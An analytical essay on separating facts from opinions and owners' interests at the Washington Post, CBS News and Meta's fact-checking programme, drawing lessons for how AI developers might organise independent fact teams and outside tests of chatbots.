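American newspapers have tried to separate facts from opinions for about a century, mostly within the same institution. When a state debates its minimum wage, a newspaper might describe studies of job losses on page 3 and run an editorial calling for an increase on page 20. The reporter and the editorial writer work for the same company, as separate fact and value teams inside an AI developer would.

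### Two walls under one owner

Newspapers traditionally have two walls. One separates reporters from the people who write editorials and choose opinion columns. The other separates journalists from the owner's commercial interests, so that a reporter can investigate a restaurant chain that buys a lot of advertising.

Under the 2020 version of The Washington Post's published rules, the separation of news columns from editorial pages is "solemn and complete". The rules also include a principle that Eugene Meyer, then the owner, wrote in 1935, that the newspaper's duty is to its readers and the public, "not to the private interests of its owners". Meyer thought independence was good for business too. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, he saw a respected, independent editorial page as one key to the newspaper's success.

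On the news side, reporters are primarily responsible for checking their own facts. Department editors usually review a story first, then copy editors, and senior editors oversee all news coverage. A story that depends on a single unnamed source must be discussed with the executive editor. The opinion pages have their own editor, who chooses the columns and cartoons. But the publisher and the owner are above both the executive editor and the opinions editor. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has owned the *Post* since 2013. He recruited David Shipley as opinions editor in 2022 and later hired the publisher, Will Lewis. No outside body enforces the rules, so both walls depend on the owner's restraint.

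### Endorsements and news coverage

If the wall between news and opinion holds, a newspaper's endorsement shouldn't predict how its reporters cover the race. Kahn and Kenney (2002), in *The Slant of the News*, compared endorsements with news coverage in more than 60 US Senate campaigns across three election years. The news pages favoured the candidate the editorial page had endorsed, and the link was strongest in coverage of sitting senators. Voters, especially those who read the local newspaper every day, also thought better of endorsed candidates.

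This doesn't prove that editorial writers influenced reporters. A candidate who runs a good campaign may earn both the endorsement and the better coverage, or both departments may cater to readers who prefer one party.

Economists later found a similar pattern in coverage of unemployment, a topic less tied to a candidate's merits. When unemployment was high, newspapers that usually endorsed Democrats covered it more under a Republican president than under a Democratic one, compared with newspapers that usually endorsed Republicans. Readers' politics didn't explain the difference, and inflation coverage showed no such pattern. The difference could have appeared even if every unemployment figure the newspapers printed was correct. A chatbot could be slanted in the same way if it mentioned job losses more often when one party had proposed a wage rise than when the other had.

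The evidence on whether owners shape the news is mixed. In 2010 the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured slant in more than 400 newspapers by counting phrases that one party in Congress preferred, such as "death tax" for the estate tax. Readers' politics explained about a fifth of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity explained much less. But the political scientists Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain found that after the Sinclair Broadcast Group bought several local television stations in 2017, those stations' coverage moved to the right relative to other stations in the same markets. Most owners may give their audience what it wants, but an owner with strong political aims can change the news.

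### Whether readers notice the line

In print, page layout helps readers tell an editorial from a report. Online, people often reach an article through a search or a link and never see the section it belongs to. When Duke University's Reporters' Lab examined 49 American news sites in 2017, only about 40% labelled article types, and most of those labelled only opinion pieces. In an experiment at the University of Texas at Austin, nearly half the participants didn't notice whether a story had a label.

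Labels can also be hard to interpret. The *Post*'s 2020 rules allow analysis and commentary in the news columns if they are plainly labeled. "Analysis" means interpretation based on evidence, "Perspective" means discussion with a point of view, and "Opinion" means a column or blog from the Opinions section. Probably few readers could explain how "Perspective" differs from "Opinion", and many Americans have trouble telling factual statements from opinions.

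A chatbot can remove the line between news and opinion. If it summarises an opinion column about job losses together with a news report, the user may get a single paragraph with no sign that half of it came from a columnist.

### The *Washington Post* changes its opinion pages

In October 2024 Bezos stopped the *Post* from publishing a planned endorsement of Kamala Harris for president. The following February he announced that the opinion pages would support "personal liberties and free markets" every day and leave opposing views to other publishers, and Shipley resigned. Michigan Public's *Jeff Bezos' revamp of 'Washington Post' opinions leads editor to quit* (2025) reports that Shipley had wanted a broader, more pluralistic section, and had pointed out to Bezos that *The Wall Street Journal*'s opinion pages had followed a similar policy for decades.

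Bezos's policy against opinion pieces that oppose free markets could well exclude a column calling for an $18 minimum wage, but it would not apply to a news story reporting that an earlier increase had eliminated few jobs. The policy didn't breach the wall between news and opinion, because it covers only opinion and owners have usually been free to set the editorial line. The dispute is about the wall between the paper's journalism and its owner's business interests, because Amazon and Bezos's space company, Blue Origin, have federal contracts worth billions of dollars.

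Bezos's stated reasons were that endorsements make a newspaper look biased and that readers can now find every view on the internet. Marty Baron, a former executive editor, called the February change "craven" and said Bezos was "basically fearful" of President Trump. Bezos had conceded in October that he was "not an ideal owner" when it came to the appearance of conflict, and Nieman Lab (2025) quoted that statement alongside his later memo. Outsiders can't tell which account of his motives is right, so even an honest decision looks suspicious. This is a weakness of relying on an owner's restraint.

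According to NPR's *Bezos' changes at 'Washington Post' lead to mass subscription cancellations — again* (2025), more than 300,000 digital subscribers, over 12% of the total, cancelled between the blocked endorsement and election day. Another 75,000 cancelled within about two days of the February announcement. A *Post* executive said the newspaper had gained 400,000 new subscribers, often at steep discounts. Readers who objected to the opinion pages could protest only by cancelling the whole newspaper, which also took money from the reporters.

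In February 2026 the *Post* laid off about a third of its staff, including hundreds of reporters, as Tangle reported. The newspaper already had financial problems, so the cancellations can't explain all of the layoffs. The opinion section may have found a new audience. Its editor, Adam O'Neal, cited audience growth when he announced his departure (Katz, 2026, *Washington Post Opinion Editor Adam O'Neal to Step Down After One Year*).

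The news pages seem to have kept most of their independence. Matt Murray, the executive editor, told the newsroom in February 2025 that its work would not change, and later said there had been "zero meddling" by Bezos, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Executive Editor Matt Murray Sees ‘Zero Meddling’ From Jeff Bezos*. Murray works for Bezos, so his word alone wouldn't be enough to show this. But the Columbia Journalism Review also found no evidence of interference in the newsroom, and argued that any interference would have come out because journalists tend to talk. This is fairly good evidence that Bezos gave no orders, but weaker evidence that nobody held back from proposing stories.

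Coverage of the *Post* itself was an exception. Ruth Marcus, a columnist who had worked at the newspaper for four decades, resigned in March 2025 and accused Lewis of refusing to publish a column in which she disagreed with the new policy. NPR's *A top 'Washington Post' columnist resigns, accusing publisher of killing piece* (2025) adds that Murray had blocked reporters from covering the turmoil at the newspaper. Bezos may not have asked him to do so, but readers had to learn about the turmoil from other outlets.

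Later that year, the *Post* published three editorials on subjects in which Bezos had a financial interest without disclosing it. According to Kennedy in *The Washington Post runs three editorials failing to disclose Jeff Bezos’ conflicts*, one praised Trump's White House ballroom, to which Amazon had donated; another supported military nuclear reactors, which could help an Amazon investment; and the third called for Washington to approve self-driving cars, soon after Amazon's car company had announced plans to operate there. NPR (2025) found that the newspaper's reporters still routinely disclosed such interests. Both departments had the same owner and the same conflicts, so the difference suggests that professional habits on the news side had some effect on disclosure.

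Opinion writers had some protection that came from outside the *Post*'s own rules. The newspaper dismissed the columnist Karen Attiah in 2025 over social media posts. It had to rehire her in August 2026, according to Techdirt, which is openly hostile to Bezos.

### A watchdog at CBS News

The government helped design the safeguard at CBS News. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters, was investigating a complaint about how the programme *60 Minutes* had edited an interview with Harris. Trump had also sued over the interview. In July 2025 the FCC allowed David Ellison's company Skydance to buy CBS's parent company Paramount, after Skydance agreed to employ an ombudsman for two years to evaluate claims of bias.

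An ombudsman, or public editor, traditionally investigates complaints about a news organisation and publishes the findings. Paramount chose Kenneth Weinstein, a former head of the conservative Hudson Institute, as ombudsman for CBS News and gave him no public role. Bauder (2025) also noted in *CBS News’ new ombudsman has background and duties that differ* that he had little background in journalism. Paramount's president called the position a "transparency vehicle, not an oversight vehicle", according to SAN's *CBS hires conservative ombudsman as part of merger pledge to report bias*. Weinstein passes complaints to Paramount's executives, who decide whether to raise them with CBS News.

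A month after his appointment, Ellison made Bari Weiss, the founder of the opinion site *The Free Press*, editor-in-chief of CBS News. That December she held back a *60 Minutes* report on a prison in El Salvador hours before it was due to air. Weiss said the report wasn't ready, but its correspondent, Sharyn Alfonsi, said the decision was political. By June 2026 Weiss had removed Alfonsi and two other correspondents who accused her of putting political bias into their stories. CBS News denies editorial meddling.

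This was the kind of complaint an ombudsman should examine. But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CBS News hired an independent watchdog. What’s he doing?* (2026), reprinted from *The New York Times*, found that Weinstein had made no public statement in nine months. Two people said he had told employees he was scheduled to work one day a month. When a Democratic congressman wrote to him about the editing of an interview with Trump, Paramount's general counsel replied instead. Paramount said Weinstein had independently assessed the issues brought to him. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, didn't think he needed to investigate the correspondents' complaints.

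Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) alleges that the ombudsman's appointment may have been one of several favours to win the government's approval for mergers. Nobody has established why Paramount agreed to it. Carr said the ombudsman would promote transparency and accountability, but an ombudsman who can't publish is poorly suited to doing that.

The effect on CBS's journalism is also in dispute. *What Bari Weiss ‘murdered’ at CBS News* (Idfresne, 2026) argued in June that the *60 Minutes* audience had recovered under Weiss. *Bari Weiss' pro-MAGA CBS News pivot is falling flat* (Tesfaye, 2026) argued in October that ratings and credibility were suffering. Both are opinion pieces for outlets with opposite politics, and ratings can't show whether the reporting became more or less accurate. A public report from the ombudsman on the disputed stories would have been more useful.

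Paramount later sought to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN. The Desk's *Paramount weighs independent board over CBS News, CNN concerns* (2026) reported that Paramount executives considered an independent board for the two news organizations to ease concerns about the deal. In *When the Watchdog Doesn't Bark*, Alfonsi objects that Paramount's directors appoint every member of the resulting board, which reports to the company's compliance chief and has no power over appointments or stories. Alfonsi has an obvious stake in the dispute, but the flaws she identifies are specific.

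She prefers the committee that Rupert Murdoch accepted when he bought *The Wall Street Journal* in 2007, which has binding powers to protect the newsroom. Removing the top editor was supposed to require the committee's approval, but in 2008 that editor agreed to resign under pressure from the new owners, and the committee learned only afterwards. A veto over dismissals protects the newsroom much less if the owner can negotiate a resignation in private.

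### What an AI developer could borrow

A chatbot has no separate page for opinion, so it can mix estimates and judgments in one sentence. If it tells a senator that a wage rise carries "a modest risk of losing 2% of restaurant jobs", the 2% is an estimate and "modest" is a judgment. The developer could have it give the estimate first and the judgment separately, but if nearly half of readers miss a label on an article, many users will miss a subtler one in a chat. The separation would therefore have to happen mostly inside the company, before anyone sees an answer.

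Slant in an AI model is harder to monitor than slant in a newspaper. An owner who wants to slant the news has to involve reporters and editors, any of whom might resign or call a rival newspaper. At xAI, a single employee was able to tell Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk. Users noticed because the instruction was in the system prompt, and they would probably have found a similar change made in training harder to trace.

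A developer could appoint the head of its fact team for a fixed term, separately from the people responsible for the product. Outside directors would have to approve any dismissal and would interview any head who resigned early. The team would also need a protected budget, because a company can weaken its fact-checking by cutting staff without changing any of the team's findings.

Published rules would help if they covered the developer's own interests. A company that sells ordering software to restaurants might gain from a higher minimum wage, because human staff would become more expensive. Its chatbot could disclose this when a senator asks about raising the wage, much as the *Post*'s reporters disclose Bezos's holdings. The fact team should also be free to correct what the chatbot says about the developer, since this is the kind of subject on which the *Post*'s newsroom was least free.

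A public editor may be more valuable at an AI company than at a newspaper. *The New York Times* dropped the position in 2017, partly because online critics could respond to its articles instantly. Those critics could all read the same article, whereas most chatbot conversations are private. A public editor could examine complaints alongside the system prompts and records of training changes, which outsiders can't see. The job would need a fixed term, enough paid time to investigate, and the right to publish findings without executives' approval.

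## What happened when platforms gave fact-checking to outside organisations

In December 2016 Facebook (now Meta) began paying outside organisations to rate the accuracy of posts, while it continued to decide what happened to those posts. The two roles were more separate than those of a newspaper's reporters and editorial writers, who work for the same owner. The programme ran in the United States until April 2025 and continues elsewhere. It is probably the closest precedent for an AI developer that lets outsiders rule on facts but decides for itself how its model behaves.

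### From certificate to penalty

To take part, an organisation needs a certificate from the International Fact-Checking Network, which belongs to the Poynter Institute, a journalism school. Members promise to hold all sides to the same standard, to be open about their sources, funding and methods, and to correct their mistakes publicly. An outside assessor reviews their work. In Europe, Meta also accepts a certificate from a regional network. Requiring a certificate makes it harder for Meta to hire only friendly reviewers, though the International Fact-Checking Network isn't entirely independent of those reviewers, since Poynter also owns PolitiFact, one of the American partners.

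According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, software looks for likely misinformation using signals such as user reports and comments that express disbelief, and fact-checkers can also find posts themselves. PolitiFact says fact-checkers then apply their own editorial standards to decide which claims to check, and research those claims with documents, data and interviews.

Meta writes the rating scale, but it says in *Content ratings fact-checkers use* that it doesn't change the ratings. It added "altered" and "missing context" in August 2020, as Rappler reported. The current scale works like this:

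| Rating | What it covers | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| False | Claims with no basis in fact, such as invented quotes | Adds a notice and greatly reduces the post's reach |
| Altered | Edited or synthetic media that could mislead | The same |
| Partly false | Some wrong facts, or an opinion that rests on them | Adds a notice and reduces reach less |
| Missing context | Material that implies a false claim without stating it | Adds a notice but generally leaves reach alone |
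| Satire or true | Satire that people might take literally, or accurate content | Attaches the fact-checker's article without a warning |

Meta also rejects ads that include content in the first four categories and doesn't recommend that content to users. Anyone who repeatedly posts false or altered content faces further penalties for 90 days, according to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* (2024). Meta moves all their posts down other people's feeds, and pages, groups and websites that repeatedly post such content can't advertise or earn money.

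Suppose a restaurant owner posts that the state should block the next minimum-wage rise because the last one eliminated 50,000 jobs, when the best estimate is 5,000. A fact-checker can rate the post partly false because the opinion rests on a wrong number. Meta then shows the whole post to fewer people, which reduces the reach of the opinion as well as the number. If a second owner writes "tens of thousands of jobs", the rating usually won't carry over. Meta extends ratings only to nearly identical posts, since a small change in wording can make a claim true. A chatbot words its answers differently each time, so a fact body for AI couldn't rely on this kind of matching.

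Meta's "Missing context" rating covers selective truths, most of which Evans and colleagues' standard would allow. A post that uses data selectively to imply a false conclusion would get a notice. But the fact-checker has to predict what readers will infer, and that is harder to prove than an error in a number.

People can appeal a rating, or correct the post and ask for the rating to be removed. Appeals normally go to the organisation that made the rating rather than to an independent body.

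In general, fact-checkers weren't supposed to rate opinions, and they couldn't rate what politicians said in their own posts and ads. Facebook argued that a private company shouldn't referee political debate and that voters should be able to judge politicians' words for themselves. When Donald Trump announced in November 2022 that he was running for president again, Meta told its partners to stop checking him. If a senator made the restaurant owner's claim about 50,000 jobs, it would carry no notice, although far more people might believe it.

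### Where the division broke

The exemption for opinion gave Facebook a way to overrule its fact-checkers without changing their ratings. In August 2019 the *Washington Examiner* published an opinion article by two members of the CO2 Coalition, a group that thinks carbon dioxide emissions benefit the planet. They argued that climate models had greatly exaggerated warming. Climate Feedback, one of Facebook's fact-checking partners, rated the article false after scientists working with it reviewed the piece. The coalition complained, and Facebook removed the label on the grounds that the article was opinion.

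Whether models have exaggerated warming is an empirical question. The article also contained opinions, but the label was about the evidence. Facebook had given outsiders authority over facts while keeping the authority to decide what counted as a fact, and a complaint from one side was enough to make it use that authority. The current scale is better because it lets a fact-checker call such an article partly false, but the fact-checker must still find a provably false claim, and a careful writer can avoid making one.

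In another dispute, the journalist John Stossel sued Facebook and its fact-checking partner in 2021 over labels on two climate videos. One label linked to a review of a claim Stossel said he had never made, that poor management and not climate change causes forest fires. Facebook's lawyers argued that the labels themselves were "protected opinion", and a federal court dismissed the case in 2022. The phrase is a technical term in defamation law, which often protects interpretations of disclosed evidence. Still, a user who saw "missing context" under a video was unlikely to read it as one organisation's opinion.

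Facebook wasn't always willing to intervene. In November 2021 Lead Stories, one of its fact-checking partners, put a "missing context" label on a *British Medical Journal* investigation into a contractor that had worked on Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial. The journal's editors protested that the fact-check had identified no factual error. Lead Stories was worried about what readers would conclude about the vaccine. Facebook left the matter to Lead Stories, so the journal had to appeal to the organisation it was complaining about.

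Meta alone controlled the penalties. In August 2020 NBC News reported, from leaked documents, that Facebook staff had removed strikes against several conservative pages, including Breitbart's, partly because they feared accusations of bias. Facebook replied that fact-checkers controlled the ratings but the company was responsible for how it treated repeat offenders. This was accurate, and it meant that a page could collect false ratings without facing the advertised penalties. Meta later let users stop debunked posts from being demoted in their own feeds, as Media Matters noted. This was a value decision too, and arguably a fair one, because those users could still see the warning.

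Meta also paid the fact-checkers and was the largest source of income for many of them, which gave them good reason to avoid antagonising the company. As the funder, Meta could also end the arrangement whenever it liked.

### The end of the American programme

Meta reduced the fact-checking programme's influence before closing it. Facebook had limited the reach of a story about Joe Biden's son Hunter while fact-checkers considered it. After a dispute over the story, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would stop demoting posts awaiting review. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* calls this the first step towards ending the programme, because a hoax could spread freely until fact-checkers had rated it.

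On 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would replace its American fact-checkers with a version of Community Notes. According to PBS's *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, the company said that the fact-checkers had their own biases and had ended up checking too much. City AM's *Zuckerberg's Meta drops fact checking filters in return to 'free speech'* quotes Zuckerberg's complaint that the programme had "destroyed more trust than it created". It also quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, who mentioned the new administration and president when explaining the timing.

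The fact-checkers replied that they had never removed or hidden anything. They rated posts, and Meta decided how many people saw them. PolitiFact also pointed out that Meta had publicly praised the programme in 2021.

The fact-checkers seem to be right that Meta controlled the penalties. If Meta thought that lowering a post's reach was too close to censorship, it could have kept the labels and dropped the demotion. Its complaint about which claims the fact-checkers chose to check is harder to dismiss. Fact-checkers mostly agree on verdicts but rarely check the same claims, so a programme could be slanted even if every rating were correct. Meta could have addressed this by assigning some posts at random, which would also have shown whether the fact-checkers' own choices were slanted.

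Outside the United States, Meta still uses certified fact-checkers, and it may still demote suspect posts before anyone has reviewed them. It has asked the Oversight Board only which countries to leave out if it expands its notes, and Just Security stresses that the board "neither endorses nor opposes" the expansion itself. Full Fact's *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution* reports that the board found notes inadequate as the only remedy for harmful misinformation. The European network, EFCSN (2026), wants Meta to combine notes with professional fact-checks. Full Fact and EFCSN both have a stake in the fact-checking programme's survival. Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, says the company will go on removing misinformation that could contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere with political processes, so Meta will still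 rule on some facts itself even where notes replace fact-checkers.

### Whether labels change minds

Warning labels appear to work fairly well in experiments. In 2024 the psychologists Cameron Martel and David Rand pooled 21 experiments in which about 14,000 participants saw true and false news posts with or without fact-checkers' warnings. The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. The reductions were smaller, about 13% and 17%, among the people who trusted fact-checkers least.

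But people scrolling through a feed may skip headlines that participants in an experiment have to look at. A missing label can also mislead. In a 2020 study, Gordon Pennycook, Rand and two colleagues found that when some false headlines carried warnings, participants rated the unlabelled false ones as more accurate than they otherwise would have. This effect could matter a lot because fact-checkers can reach only a small share of posts. Similarly, a chatbot that flagged a few disputed claims about the minimum wage might make its other claims seem checked.

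### Why unequal penalties don't prove bias

In a 2019 Pew survey, 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats. One obvious source of suspicion is that conservatives get more penalties. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 presidential election. Users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those who had shared a pro-Biden one, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. The pro-Trump group had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites.

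An example shows how an even-handed rule can produce a gap like this. Imagine 1,000 users on each side. On one side 100 of them regularly share false stories, and on the other side 20 do. The rule catches 80% of these users and wrongly penalises 1% of everyone else:

first side: 0.80 × 100 + 0.01 × 900 = 89 penalties

second side: 0.80 × 20 + 0.01 × 980 ≈ 26 penalties

The first side gets more than three times as many penalties, although the rule is equally accurate for both. Equal penalties wouldn't prove fairness either, since a platform could equalise them here only by ignoring most offenders on the first side or punishing innocent people on the second. An auditor looking for bias has to compare the error rates.

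That requires an independent list of who shared falsehoods, and critics can say that the list is biased too, as the libertarian magazine Reason did when it covered the study. Mosleh and colleagues had partly answered this objection by having ordinary people rate the news sites. The gap remained when politically balanced groups did the rating, and even when only Republicans did. Similar patterns appeared in data from 16 countries. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (2025) later used Community Notes instead of experts. Community Notes requires agreement between people who usually disagree, and it flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

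These results don't show that Twitter or Meta was unbiased. The ratings covered whole sites, not single posts, and Twitter may have suspended many of the users for reasons other than misinformation. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the imbalance is not evidence of biased policies. But a platform could be biased even if the groups of users also behaved differently, and the total number of penalties wouldn't separate the two effects.

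Unequal penalties still reduce support for a fact body, and explaining the arithmetic may not help much. A conservative user sees friends lose reach but doesn't see all the posts the fact-checkers chose from. Politicians on the penalised side also gain by attacking the fact-checkers, whether or not the ratings are right. A fact body for AI could reduce the damage by publishing its error rates for each side and having critics from both parties recheck a random sample of its rulings. If its rulings also carried no automatic penalties, it could correct a figure for job losses without making anyone's opinion harder to find.

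### Government pressure on the raters

After January 2025, the US government began acting against people who rate information. One of the main targets was NewsGuard, a company that scores the reliability of news outlets. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had accused it of leading advertising boycotts against conservative media and of not holding left-leaning outlets to the same standards. NewsGuard says its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have complained about low scores.

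In May 2025 the FTC demanded extensive records from NewsGuard, including the identities of the outlets it had rated and its employees since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The FTC denied retaliating for protected speech and dropped the demand in April.

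By then the FTC had found a more effective way to limit NewsGuard's influence. As a condition of approving a merger, it had in effect barred the advertising group Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings. In settlements with Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, it then stopped three more groups from steering clients' money according to views on the "veracity of news reporting", unless an advertiser explicitly asks. NewsGuard can still publish any rating, but its potential customers have much less freedom to act on one. The same method would work on a fact body for AI, because a government could leave the body's rulings alone but forbid developers to use them.

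A federal judge refused to suspend the restrictions because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and the appeal judges questioned its lawyer about the harm on 6 October 2026, as Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports. They don't appear to have ruled yet.

The FTC also withdrew demands to Media Matters, a progressive watchdog, and the Global Disinformation Index, which assessed the risk of disinformation on news sites. In May 2026 the agency settled with Media Matters and promised not to issue a comparable demand, according to Mondaq's *FTC settles with watchdog journalism non-profit Media Matters for America*. The Index says in its lawsuit that its staff had already fallen from 22 to four and that it had stopped publishing its exclusion list for fear of further retaliation.

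The government also used immigration law. Knight Institute's *Technology researchers challenge Trump policy threatening deportation for work on social media* describes reported instructions to consular officers to check whether visa applicants had worked in fields such as fact-checking and content moderation, and to seek grounds for refusing those they considered complicit in censorship. According to PolitiFact, the State Department sanctioned five people under the policy: Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four campaigners, including Imran Ahmed, a US permanent resident who founded the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and a founder of the Global Disinformation Index.

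On 14 July 2026 Judge James Boasberg blocked the policy, finding that it probably violated the free speech of foreign researchers in the country, Raymond reported. Ars Technica's *Judge* (2026) explains that the policy authorised investigations of individuals but didn't require officials to deport anyone. The order applies only while the lawsuit continues, so a foreign economist might reasonably want more certainty before joining an American fact body.

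In July the FTC asked for public comments on a draft policy statement on "AI accuracy". Masnick (2026), in *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke*, expects the agency to use the policy against answers the administration dislikes. He is a fierce critic of Ferguson, but the worry is reasonable given how the agency treated NewsGuard. The FTC would be enforcing its own judgments about accuracy while restricting private ones.

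### Outside tests of chatbots

Nobody has given outside organisations a formal role in rating chatbot answers like the one Meta gave its fact-checkers. Journalists and nonprofits still test chatbots, and did so several times for the American midterm elections of November 2026. Questions about how to vote are a good place to start because most have an official answer that neither party disputes.

States United's *AI and Elections* put voters' questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI, and collected 497 answers across six states in a preliminary round in September and October 2025. A fact body that ran such tests would have to decide in advance which version of a chatbot to test, since a model can behave differently with a different system prompt or without web search. The version voters use seems the most useful to test.

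When the questions are more political, the choice of what to count as a failure greatly affects the score. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots. It found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, but a failure of accuracy, bias or choice of sources in 90%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The larger number combines factual errors with judgments about fairness. Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, used to run news partnerships at Meta and hopes the study will make developers more accountable. The Star reported in *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) that Anthropic asked to see the underlying data and said it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. That reply doesn't address the factual errors, though it may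 answer the charge of bias.

Chatbots did better at recognising foreign propaganda. In a test described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine would be "ecstatic". The comparison is useful because people who stop using chatbots will get their facts from other sources, which also contain mistakes.

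The average can also hide who gets the wrong answers. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) therefore examined differences between languages as well as accuracy and sourcing. A fact body that tested only in English could certify a chatbot that regularly gave Spanish-speaking voters the wrong deadline.

These testers are more independent than Meta's partners were, since the companies they test can't end the work by cancelling a contract. But the testers can't see system prompts or training changes, and a product may change during a study. States United found that in early February 2026 Google's AI began to replace its written summaries with lists of links, more often for election questions than for others. This change could improve an accuracy score, because a list of links doesn't state a deadline that could be wrong, but voters would have to work out the answer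 themselves.
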